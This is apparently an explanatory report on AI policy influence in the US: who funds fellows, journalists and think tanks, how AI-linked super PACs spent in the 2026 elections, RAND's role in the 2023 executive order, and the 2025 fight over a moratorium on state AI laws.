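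Horizon also stands out because its fellows may get advice from other groups funded by its main early donor, Coefficient. A Horizon fellow in a Senate office might receive a briefing from IAPS and an endorsement from ARI, and then call a CSET researcher for a second opinion. Coefficient has funded all four organisations, so the senator would have heard from a narrower range of people than it seemed. An office can guard against this fairly easily by asking its advisers who funds them. The public can see where most fellows work, but not what they wrote or which advice the member followed.

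### Paying journalists

Congressional aides read the news, and an article can lead a member to ask for a hearing. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays fellows to work at outlets such as Bloomberg, the Guardian and NBC News. It took on seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Open Philanthropy was its largest donor. The Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each gave between $100,000 and $1 million.

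The newsroom gets a reporter whose salary someone else pays, which helps when money is short. NBC took on its Tarbell fellow about a month before announcing large layoffs. The fellow later covered accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence critics, including the Future of Life Institute. NBC told readers that the institute helped fund the centre that paid the reporter.

The Examiner found that the 2025 fellows often wrote about AI safety and regulation, and argued that the programme amplified its donors' worries. But many of the articles were about chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating or data centres' energy use, which reporters with no link to Tarbell also cover often. The Examiner did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, so its review can't show that the funding changed what they wrote. The programme may still have increased the amount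 of AI coverage by paying for more people to report on it.

Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that the centre is independent of its donors and that fellows and newsrooms have "complete autonomy from Tarbell". Tarbell says it chooses applicants for their journalism and their understanding of AI, whatever their views.

Training for journalists is common. The National Press Foundation has run a Washington reporting fellowship since 1987 and chose 20 people for 2026, according to *NPF Names 20 Journalists for Paul Miller Fellowship 2026 Class*. The fellows attend monthly sessions on covering institutions such as the White House and the Supreme Court. Tarbell goes further by paying the salaries of reporters who cover a subject on which its donors want new laws. Readers are unlikely to know about this funding unless the outlet mentions it, as NBC did.

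## How are the groups tied to spending on elections?

Some of the people who brief Congress on AI also direct campaign money. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), leads Public First Action, a nonprofit with its own super PACs. On the industry side, the super PAC Leading the Future funds Build American AI, which runs ads for federal rules instead of state ones. A member of Congress may therefore hear about a bill from an advocate whose allies could spend millions for or against her at the next election.

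### The two main networks

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and works through an arm for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors. Leading the Future and Build American AI make much the same argument. An early advertisement against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules".

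The nonprofit Public First Action is at the centre of the rival network. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* lists three super PACs tied to it: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and the bipartisan Public First PAC. Carson runs the nonprofit with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. The group wants safety standards, transparency rules and freedom for states to go further, which is close to what ARI and its allies asked of the Senate in September 2026.

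Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and had given $40 million by November. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that the company barred the use of this money on elections. The restriction probably matters less than it seems, because a gift that pays for public education frees other donors' money for campaigns. It also doesn't cover personal gifts, such as the $1 million that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network.

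ARI refuses money from companies, but its president, Carson, also runs a group that has accepted $40 million from Anthropic. He may therefore have a reason not to offend Anthropic even if ARI itself takes none of its money. The best evidence against such influence is that ARI's demands to the Senate went further than Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked a month later.

None of these ties is illegal in itself. Super PACs may not coordinate their spending with candidates, but they may share leaders, donors and plans with 501(c)(4) groups such as ARI and Public First Action. Carson can discuss a bill's text with a congresswoman, but if he also learned her campaign's advertising plans and used them to place Public First's ads, that spending would probably no longer count as independent. The Campaign Legal Center wants stronger rules on independence. By its count, AI companies, executives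 and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups before the 2026 election.

Leading the Future names its donors but is less open about its spending. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

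Meta put $45 million into one of its own committees, the American Technology Excellence Project, which fights state AI bills, and $65 million into two others, one for each party. Two newer committees, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mainly attack candidates they consider too friendly to the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI company employees and teachers' unions.

### How much they raised and spent

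| As of | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before 23 June 2026 | $43.3 million | AI-focused super PACs' spending on congressional races |
| End of June | More than $200 million | What the two main networks said they had raised |
| Mid-October | $28.4 million | Leading the Future's spending up to then |
| 6 November | $72.3 million | AI-focused super PACs' spending, including $44.4 million from committees that want stronger safeguards |

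Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* credits the June spending figure to the research group OpenSecrets. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) used fundraising totals that the groups supplied: $125 million for Leading the Future and $80 million for Public First Action.

Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but its official filings for the year showed only a little over $50 million, according to Shaw (2026), in *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor*. The larger figure probably included promised donations. Andreessen and Horowitz had each given $12.5 million by the end of that year and later doubled it. But Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, as Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs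 gain ground*, reported in October. Leading the Future received no new donations from July to September, and an aide to the investor Ron Conway said that Conway regretted giving. The network still had more than $20 million, so lack of money doesn't explain why it did so little in the autumn.

The committees asking for stronger safeguards outspent the industry side by about 60%, according to the November total in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Stan cites a different tracker, which put the total at $79 million across 68 seats. Neither figure includes the committees' post-election reports, which were due on 3 December.

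### The race in New York's 12th district

In October 2025, Bores entered the Democratic primary for an open seat in Manhattan. The district is a Democratic stronghold, so the primary would in effect decide who won the seat. Leading the Future had spent $2.4 million against him by early April and more than $8.1 million by the end of the primary. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to Stan. Sledge's total for the two networks is $21.3 million, which is lower than these two figures combined. Stan's figure may include spending by allied groups, since the difference is roughly what You Can Push Back, a committee started by the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen, had spent on Bores. Even the lower total is 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries nationwide.

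Bores, the candidate Leading the Future most wanted to stop, lost on 23 June, finishing second to Micah Lasher. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. As the district's new member, he may well vote on AI bills much as Bores would have.

Leading the Future denies that it opposes all state AI laws. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, told CNBC that it supports the RAISE Act as signed. But it supported the act only after New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting duties and penalties. It kept spending against Bores because he had pushed for the stronger version.

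Bores lost even though his supporters outspent those attacking him by nearly two to one, $15 million to $8 million. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the attacks had backfired. "The backlash from their push elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes", he said, as quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Calvin has a reason to say this, because he wants the kind of law that Bores wrote. But Michigan Public had also observed, before the vote, that the many advertisements and texts seemed mainly to raise Bores's profile in a crowded field. If so, the $8 million may have helped him. The result alone doesn't show how much the attacks, the support and the candidates themselves each mattered.

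The race could either discourage other state legislators from writing AI laws or encourage them to. Writing one drew millions of dollars in spending against Bores, but it also brought him even more money in support and enough attention to start a national organisation three months after he lost.

### The November results

Leading the Future did badly in close general elections. Its largest expenditure was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost, as did the House candidates the group backed in Montana and North Carolina, one in each state. According to Gage, the group's wins were in safe seats, except for the win by Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who beat a Republican backed by Public First.

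Public First's results split by party. All four Democrats Gage lists won, including Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 53. Public First Action had put a further $3 million behind him in October, according to *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026). Of the five Republicans listed, only Pete Ricketts, a senator from Nebraska, won.

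All six candidates targeted by Tomorrow Together and all five targeted by Guardrails Alliance lost. Both groups targeted Jon Husted of Ohio, so there were ten candidates in total, nine of them Republicans. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in the same election, so many of the nine might have lost anyway, as Gage also warns.

### Why a high win rate proves little

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost, and two were still waiting for theirs. This record does not by itself show that the group's spending changed the results, because a committee can get a similar one by giving to candidates who are going to win anyway.

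The AI committees modelled themselves on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (56%). About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

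Counting wins doesn't show whether the money helped, because the same candidates might have won without it. For the same reason, Leading the Future's three defeats don't show that its support hurt anyone. All three candidates were Republicans in a very bad year for the party. Researchers could better estimate the money's effect by comparing backed candidates with similar ones whom no committee supported, and by looking at polls from before and after the advertisements ran.

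### What can the spending do for a bill?

There is little evidence that AI money has helped any network elect many members of Congress who agree with it. Brown (2026) reported in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* that AI and crypto groups together spent nearly $20 million on those primaries in March and mostly lost. Most of the losing money seems to have come from crypto groups, since Jesse Jackson Jr. was the only candidate backed by Leading the Future to lose up to July. White told Michigan Public that even a victory for Bores would have added only one junior member, with little power over legislation in the next few years.

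The advertisements also gave winners little mandate on AI, because a voter persuaded by a candidate's stance on MAGA has not expressed a view on testing frontier models. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big promoted Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, as someone who "fought back against MAGA", while another advertisement praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior".

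Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #85*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But more people named other issues, such as government corruption and the cost of living, and the newsletter calls AI's effect on the congressional results unclear. The center supports regulation and could have claimed a victory, which makes its caution more credible.

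Election spending may do more to gain donors access to lawmakers than to change who sits in Congress. Michael Beckel of Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, told Michigan Public that such spending "helps shape who is at the table" when members write legislation. Leading the Future's choices fit that purpose better. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending went to contested general elections. A member in a safe seat doesn't need the help, but may remember it when a donor asks for a meeting. Some of the recipients were not obvious allies. Think Big endorsed Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat who has proposed rules for AI systems used in housing and employment. Leading the Future also spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, within three months of his introducing the AI Kill Switch Act.

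This is still only evidence of what the donors wanted. Without a public log of meetings, outsiders can't tell whether the members who received support met with the industry more often. Sledge's sources had another explanation for the safe seats. They said the committees had noticed how unpopular AI was and avoided races where their help might embarrass a candidate.

The third possible effect is that fear keeps politicians quiet about AI rules. White argued that the committees mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates who might support stricter rules. The threat can work even if the money rarely changes an election result, because members who don't want to risk being one of the rare cases can avoid the subject. Wilkins, in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, quoted a prediction that in many cases "it is going to be easier to say nothing".

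Supporters of this theory usually cite crypto. Fairshake took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost in 2024, and Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins, digital currencies tied to the value of ordinary money. But President Trump also wanted that law, so fear of Fairshake is only one explanation. The threat looks weaker now that Brown has won his 2026 race to return to the Senate, despite the $64 million the crypto industry spent to stop him.

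The evidence on AI is mixed too. Nobody can count the bills that members were too frightened to introduce. But within a month of Bores's defeat, six House members had introduced the FRONTIER Act, and Moran and Ted Lieu had introduced their kill-switch bill. The FRONTIER Act is an imperfect test of whether members are frightened, because it would override some state laws, as Leading the Future wants. The kill-switch bill is a better test, and Leading the Future responded by helping one of the bill's two sponsors.

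Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members of Congress to fear the industry's political committees less after November, and predicts that Congress will pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027. That forecast depends much more on the large new Democratic majorities and Trump's signature than on any political committee's record. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future describes its work as a "multi-cycle effort" and still has more than $20 million, so members who face voters in 2028 have some reason to keep it in mind.

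## Do established institutes still have the advantage?

The strength of RAND, Brookings and CNAS is that officials already know them and in some cases already pay them. RAND, for example, runs a research centre for the Department of Homeland Security. In June 2022 the department gave RAND a contract to plan research on misinformation without inviting other bids, according to a letter from Senator Ted Cruz that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. An agency with such a contract can ask RAND about AI without finding and vetting a new adviser. However, the three institutes cannot pay for campaign advertisements, because charities must stay out of elections.

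### What each side brings

A large institute has experts on many subjects. An aide who worries that AI could help someone build a biological weapon may need a biologist, a lawyer and someone who understands AI models, and an institute like RAND can supply all three.

An established institute can also take the time to use slow methods. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports which legal and policy measures 24 American specialists thought most promising for preventing catastrophes. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer questions separately, see how the group answered, and can then change their answers. An aide who reads the results gets the judgement of 24 people rather than one author, though the organisers chose who took part.

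The new groups are usually faster. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) opened in August 2023, and within about two months Axios and Vox had covered its research and polling, as Matsakis reported. A group with a single subject can set aside its other work when a bill starts to advance. An institute that sends its reports to reviewers before publication may well publish too late for the markup.

The new groups can also take sides more freely. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) can endorse a bill and ask senators to vote for it as often as it likes. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so a sponsor can quote one of its scholars but can't add CNAS to the list of supporters.

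New and established think tanks can each copy much of what the other has. New groups hire people with long government careers, such as Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who came from the Pentagon. Older institutes set up programmes on advanced AI. The Federation of American Scientists, which dates from 1945, now has its own AI safety fellows. *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) lists their projects, including one on adding independent assessment to a Trump executive order on advanced AI.

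RAND has also taken up the new groups' main subject, artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work). Four of its staff presented a paper on the subject at a Harvard research centre and argued that national security officials should take the technology's arrival seriously, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*.

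### The same donors and many of the same people

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has given far more to some older institutes than to new groups such as ARI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). It gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of CSET's funding at the time, according to the Washington Examiner. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a $10.5 million grant to RAND in October 2023. Cruz's letter put Coefficient Giving's total gifts to RAND that year at $16 million.

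RAND's October gift alone was nearly twice the known grants for ARI and IAPS combined. CSET's money covered all its research, not only AI, but that explains little of such a large gap. At least in its early years of funding AI policy, the donor relied more on established institutes and university centres than on start-ups.

The RAND gifts were unusual in letting RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend them. A further $2.5 million came on the same terms in 2024, and Matheny divided it between a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2024) explains that the foundation had been impressed by Matheny's earlier work at IARPA (the intelligence agencies' research funder), CSET and the White House. The arrangement gives the donor little control over what RAND researchers conclude,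 but it gives Matheny, whom the donor chose to back, more power to decide what RAND studies.

RAND has published conclusions that an effective altruist donor might not welcome. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, an article on the work of RAND physical scientist Michael Vermeer, reported that researchers there found AI could cause human extinction but that this would be extremely difficult. Vermeer did not think AI research should be shut down, but he did call for stronger safety measures, so his position is compatible with much of what Coefficient's grantees want. The finding is still some evidence that the funding did not lead RAND to alarmist conclusions.

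People, like money, move easily between these organisations. Matheny took over RAND after working at CSET and in the Biden White House. Jeff Alstott, a White House colleague, joined RAND in 2022. In 2024 Matheny sat on the board of the Horizon Institute, which has placed fellows at RAND. Pirate Wires, an opinionated technology publication, reported that most of Biden's top AI staff have gone to universities and think tanks since leaving government. If some of them return under a later president, the institutions they leave will again know the people drafting policy.

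Direct cooperation is harder to document. Citing one unnamed person, Matsakis reported in 2023 that IAPS had been coordinating with CNAS, which had also received Open Philanthropy money. Neither organisation answered Semafor's questions, and "coordinating" could mean anything from a joint strategy to a few phone calls.

A clearer case is the partnership between the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. In June 2025 they brought together experts from universities, companies and government to discuss how AI might help someone make biological weapons. The Federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) set out the findings and policy options. Through the partnership, the Future of Life Institute got one of its concerns discussed in a report from a much older institute.

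The two kinds of organisation therefore complement each other as well as compete. A donor can pay RAND for research that officials will trust and also pay ARI to put pressure on senators.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND's part in President Biden's executive order on AI is the best-known case of an established institute influencing AI policy. It also shows the risks of working closely with one administration.

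On 19 September 2023, Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee and made six policy recommendations. Biden signed the order on 30 October. The order was broad and also dealt with discrimination in hiring, housing and health care. The dispute is mostly about Section 4, which required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on how they trained the models, tested their safety and protected their weights.

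That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in Section 4. Matheny had said openly, days before the signing, that RAND was helping. In September 2024, Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny that RAND apparently had an "outsized role" in the order, and that the order contained all six of Alstott's recommendations. He demanded that Matheny take no more than two weeks to explain RAND's role and name everyone there who had worked on the order.

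A RAND spokesperson described a more modest role, saying the institute had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025, a spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in writing the order and that RAND's researchers had offered their expertise when officials asked. That statement is consistent with Politico's report, because RAND staff could have written drafts at the White House's request without Matheny's involvement.

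Sella Nevo, who led a small RAND centre on biological and technological threats, objected to the suggestion that RAND had acted improperly. In VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, he said RAND had provided research to policymakers for decades. "It is literally what we do," he said. Nevo's centre had published a report on protecting model weights at about the same time, but he said the centre had not been involved in the order and that the White House had agreed similar protections with AI companies months earlier.

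The match between the order and Alstott's six recommendations is weaker evidence of RAND's influence than it looks. Alstott testified only six weeks before the signing, when the White House had probably already drafted much of the order. Alstott may have been recommending publicly what RAND had already suggested in private, or what many specialists already agreed on. The written drafts that Politico reported are much better evidence, since they would mean that RAND supplied text for the order. Those drafts are not public, so outsiders cannot compare them with the order line by line.

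Cruz attributed RAND's role to donors and companies. He cited Open Philanthropy's $16 million and Matheny's seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members have no financial stake in the company but can choose some of its directors. He wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, though most of its money comes from a Facebook fortune. He also wrote as if Matheny were still a trustee, although VentureBeat had reported that his term would end in December 2023. But Matheny was a trustee when the White House was writing the order, and a stricter institute might have asked its president to give up one of the two positions.

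People's careers probably mattered more than the grants. Matheny and Alstott had both worked on technology in Biden's White House before joining RAND, so White House officials had good reason to call them regardless of who paid for RAND's research. The grants may have let RAND hire more people to respond to officials' requests.

The order lasted less than 15 months. Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. A president can issue an executive order quickly because it needs no votes in Congress, but the next president can cancel it just as quickly. The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration also set up in 2023, survived in a new form. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured it in June 2025 as CAISI, which tests American and foreign models, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

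Some of the 2023 order's ideas may have returned. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called a new Trump order on AI "a rehash" of proposals from that order, several intelligence bills and other bipartisan legislation (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Warner had an obvious interest in saying that Trump was copying Democrats, and he listed so many sources that RAND could claim only a small share of the credit.

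The political damage lasted longer. Cruz became chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much of the chamber's AI legislation. In that role he investigated the Future of Privacy Forum, another policy nonprofit, and asked about its support for the revoked order, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*. An institute that depends on federal contracts has more to lose from such an inquiry than a small group that takes no government money.

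### What citations show

Kim and colleagues provide the best available figures on whether age and money help a think tank. In August 2026 they published an analysis of more than 1.8 million US policy documents from 231 think tanks and more than 100 government bodies, covering 1998 to September 2021. They traced which documents cited which others, and which cited scientific research.

The documents with scientific references that government bodies cited came most often from think tanks, while those without such references usually came from other parts of government. Congress relied most on think tanks, which supplied close to 58% of the science-based documents it cited.

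Committees also preferred think tanks with views close to the majority party's. When Democrats controlled the House, the odds that a committee document cited a left-leaning think tank were about 50% higher than under Republicans, and the odds that it cited a right-leaning one were about 20% lower. In the Senate, the odds for left-leaning think tanks were almost 40% higher under Democrats, but party control made no clear difference to citations of right-leaning ones.

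It also made no clear difference in either chamber for think tanks that Kim and colleagues classed as non-ideological, including RAND and CNAS. This could be an advantage for established institutes now that Democrats have won the House. The labels are rough, though. Kim and colleagues based them on organisations' positions on bills, membership of a conservative network and words in mission statements, and they classed the free-market American Enterprise Institute as non-ideological. Cruz also targeted RAND despite its non-ideological label.

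Think tanks mostly cite their own side. Left-leaning ones cited one another roughly ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, and right-leaning ones cited one another more than twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones. The division grew over the period, mainly because left-leaning think tanks became more insular. It was weaker in documents that cited scientific research, and weaker still when the research was highly influential. In those documents, both sides cited neutral institutes such as RAND more often, but did not cite each other more.

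Kim and colleagues studied what makes a think tank prominent using two measures of **citation centrality**, a think tank's position in the network of citations among think tanks. The simpler measure, indegree centrality, is the number of citations a think tank receives. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to citations from prominent think tanks. Each think tank's score is proportional to the sum of the scores of those that cite it. If two institutes each receive ten citations, one from RAND and CSIS and the other from institutes that nobody cites, they have the same indegree, but the first has a much higher eigenvector score.

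Kim and colleagues then used statistical models of 202 think tanks to estimate how much each characteristic matters when the others, including ideology and location, are equal.

| Difference between two think tanks | Eigenvector score | Citations received |
|---|---|---|
| One year older | 0.001 higher | No clear difference |
| Twice the revenue | No clear difference | About 14% more |
| 1,000 more policy documents | 0.027 higher | About 19% more |
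| Share of documents citing science 20 percentage points higher | 0.027 higher | About 16% more |

An institute's age matters little. An institute 50 years older than another would have an eigenvector score about 0.05 higher, roughly what 2,000 extra documents would add. Even that estimate fell to zero when Kim and colleagues removed eight unusual think tanks that had a large effect on the result. Age also had no statistically clear link with the number of citations.

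Revenue is a better predictor of the number of citations. Its coefficient is 0.188 on the logarithm of revenue. If that logarithm is natural, doubling revenue is associated with about 14% more expected citations, with a margin of error from about 6% to 22%. Kim and colleagues do not state which logarithm they used. The natural logarithm is the usual default in statistical software, but with base 10 the increase would be only about 6%.

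Based on the 14% figure, an institute with $100 million a year would receive about 80% more citations than an otherwise similar one with $4 million, roughly AIPI's base budget. In practice, the richer institute would also publish more, so its total advantage would be much larger. Most of that advantage would come from size rather than age.

A small think tank may be able to offset part of its disadvantage by citing more research. Doubling the share of its documents that cite science, from 20% to 40%, is associated with about as many extra citations as doubling its revenue. But these are correlations, and part of the link between revenue and citations may exist because think tanks that are cited often find it easier to raise money.

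The results are only indirect evidence about the new AI groups. The data end in September 2021, before the Institute for Progress, ARI, IAPS or AIPI was founded, and only two think tanks first appear in 2019 or later. The documents cover every policy subject, and AI may be unusual because nobody has a long record on the newest models. The list of think tanks is also broad enough to include Open Philanthropy, which mainly funds other groups.

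Citations capture only part of a think tank's influence. The results for age and revenue are based on citations by other think tanks, not by Congress. Kim and colleagues point out that influence can also travel through lobbying, private briefings, the media and people changing jobs. The new groups mainly use these methods, so citation counts probably understate their importance. Such counts would also miss RAND's reported drafts for the 2023 order, since executive orders don't cite the people who suggested their wording.

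### Who testifies

Witness lists are another way to compare the two sides, because committees can invite only a few people to each hearing. Three hearings from 2025 and 2026 illustrate the range:

| Hearing | Witness | Type of employer |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, AI policy, September 2025 | Michael Kratsios, White House | Government |
| Senate, Section 230, March 2026 | Brad Carson, ARI | New group |
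| Senate Banking Committee, June 2026 | Mike Flynn, Information Technology Industry Council | Trade association |

The table lists one witness from a new group, one from industry, one from government, and none from an established institute or a university. It is far too small to show who testifies most. It includes only one witness per hearing, but all except the first hearing had more than one, according to the U.S. Senate's record. The March hearing was also more about internet platforms than AI. A proper count would include every witness at every AI hearing in the two-year Congress, grouped by employer.

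An earlier hearing, held by a House subcommittee in December 2023, had a more varied panel. The witnesses included a Stanford law professor, representatives of two technology trade associations, and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023).

Even a complete count would leave out groups that submit written statements instead of testifying. The record of the September 2025 hearing includes a letter from the Partnership for AI Infrastructure, which did not testify. But Carson's appearance shows that a group doesn't need a long history to testify. ARI was less than three years old at the time, while RAND had been advising the government since the 1940s.

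## What did the groups do in the fight over state AI laws?

Congress came close to overriding most state AI laws in the summer of 2025. Republican leaders tried again that autumn, and President Trump then issued an executive order. In 2026, a Republican and a Democrat together drafted narrower versions of the override. New groups and established institutes worked on both sides throughout.

| When | Attempt | What it would do to state AI laws | Result |
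|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | Stop states from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| November 2025 | Clause for the defence bill | Override state AI laws | Not in the final act |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Challenge them in court and withhold some federal money | Signed, but cannot void a law by itself |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act (draft) | Override laws on developing AI models for three years | Sponsors narrowed it |
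| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Bar new duties for developers in three areas | In committee |
| November 2026 | Planned revision of the FRONTIER Act | Override only laws weaker than the federal one | Left for the next Congress |

### Where the moratorium came from

R Street first proposed a pause on AI rules in 2024, and its senior fellow Adam Thierer presented the idea to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 3 April 2025. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, Thierer (2025) would have preferred a full federal override but doubted that Congress could agree on a national framework. He therefore proposed a "learning period moratorium", which would stop certain new state and federal AI rules while lawmakers worked out which problems needed them.

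Senator Ted Cruz raised the idea of a moratorium on state AI laws at a hearing in May, according to Nguyen's report for The Verge, *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. The House committee then put a ten-year version into the budget bill. That version left federal agencies free to write new rules but would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws they had already passed.

Few people noticed the moratorium at first. Opposition only picked up after the House had passed the bill, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted she had voted for the 940-page bill without knowing the moratorium was in it. She threatened to vote against the bill if it came back from the Senate with the moratorium still there.

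A budget bill was attractive because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where Republicans had 53 seats. But the Byrd Rule keeps provisions out of such bills if they have no real effect on the budget. To satisfy the rule, Cruz rewrote the ban so that states would have to hold off on regulating AI to get certain federal grants for broadband and AI. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

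### A patchwork, or the only rules in force?

Supporters argued that AI companies cannot reasonably follow different rules in every state. Thierer wrote that legislators introduced more than 900 state AI bills in the first three months of 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. The bills used terms such as "developer" and "deployer" inconsistently, and many defined artificial intelligence differently. A start-up might therefore count as a developer in one state and a deployer in another, with different paperwork for each, and would need lawyers to determine which it was. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Cruz that he found it hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation".

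The strongest support for Thierer's argument came from Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado. Polis signed a broad AI law in 2024 but warned at the time that a patchwork of such laws would hold back innovation, and he asked Congress for a national approach.

Most state AI bills never become law, so the number of bills overstates the burden on companies. Companies have also dealt with differing state data privacy laws for years, which Nguyen describes as inconvenient for industry rather than a threat to its existence.

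Opponents of the proposed ban on state AI regulation mostly argued that on many subjects the states had written the only AI-specific rules in force, and that Congress was offering none of its own. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said the ban would have stopped states from protecting residents "while offering nothing in return at the federal level" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Associated Press).

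The Alliance for the Future replied that states could still have enforced general child-protection laws, but this does not apply to laws written specifically for AI, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI tools that copy an artist's voice without consent. Republican state senator Angela Paxton told Transformer that her legislature had just passed a law to protect children from AI, and that the moratorium would undo it.

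Much therefore depends on whether Congress would use a pause to write its own law. Supporters expected it to, since the pause was meant to give it time. Opponents thought that companies would have little reason to want a federal law if they had no state rules to worry about. Two precedents that Thierer cited give the opponents some support, because neither suggests that a temporary limit on regulation will end soon. One is a 1998 law against discriminatory state taxes on internet commerce, which Congress made permanent in 2016. The other is a 2004 limit on federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight, which runs until 2028. Thierer would answer that both industries grew.

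### The opposition in June 2025

In June, ARI publicised a letter from 260 state lawmakers, at least one from every state, urging Congress to drop preemption of state AI laws. The signers were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to MacKenzie, in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. But ARI's Brad Carson said there was "room for a debate" about overriding a targeted set of state laws if Congress passed a federal framework at the same time.

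Forty state attorneys general had written to Congress in May, and seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also asked the Senate to drop the provision. Demand Progress, an older progressive group that works on technology, organised more than 140 civil society groups against it, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The advocacy arm of the Heritage Foundation opposed it too, which put Heritage on the opposite side from R Street, another established institute on the right.

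The groups also attacked how Cruz had tied the ban to money. Cruz's side said $500 million for AI was at stake. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reported advocates' warning that a state that regulated AI could lose its share of the whole $42 billion federal broadband programme, which pays for rural internet connections. Senators from rural states could oppose that even if they had no opinion about AI.

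### The last two days

On Sunday 29 June, Cruz reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the provision's most vocal Republican critic. It cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on child safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* gives a day-by-day account of what followed.

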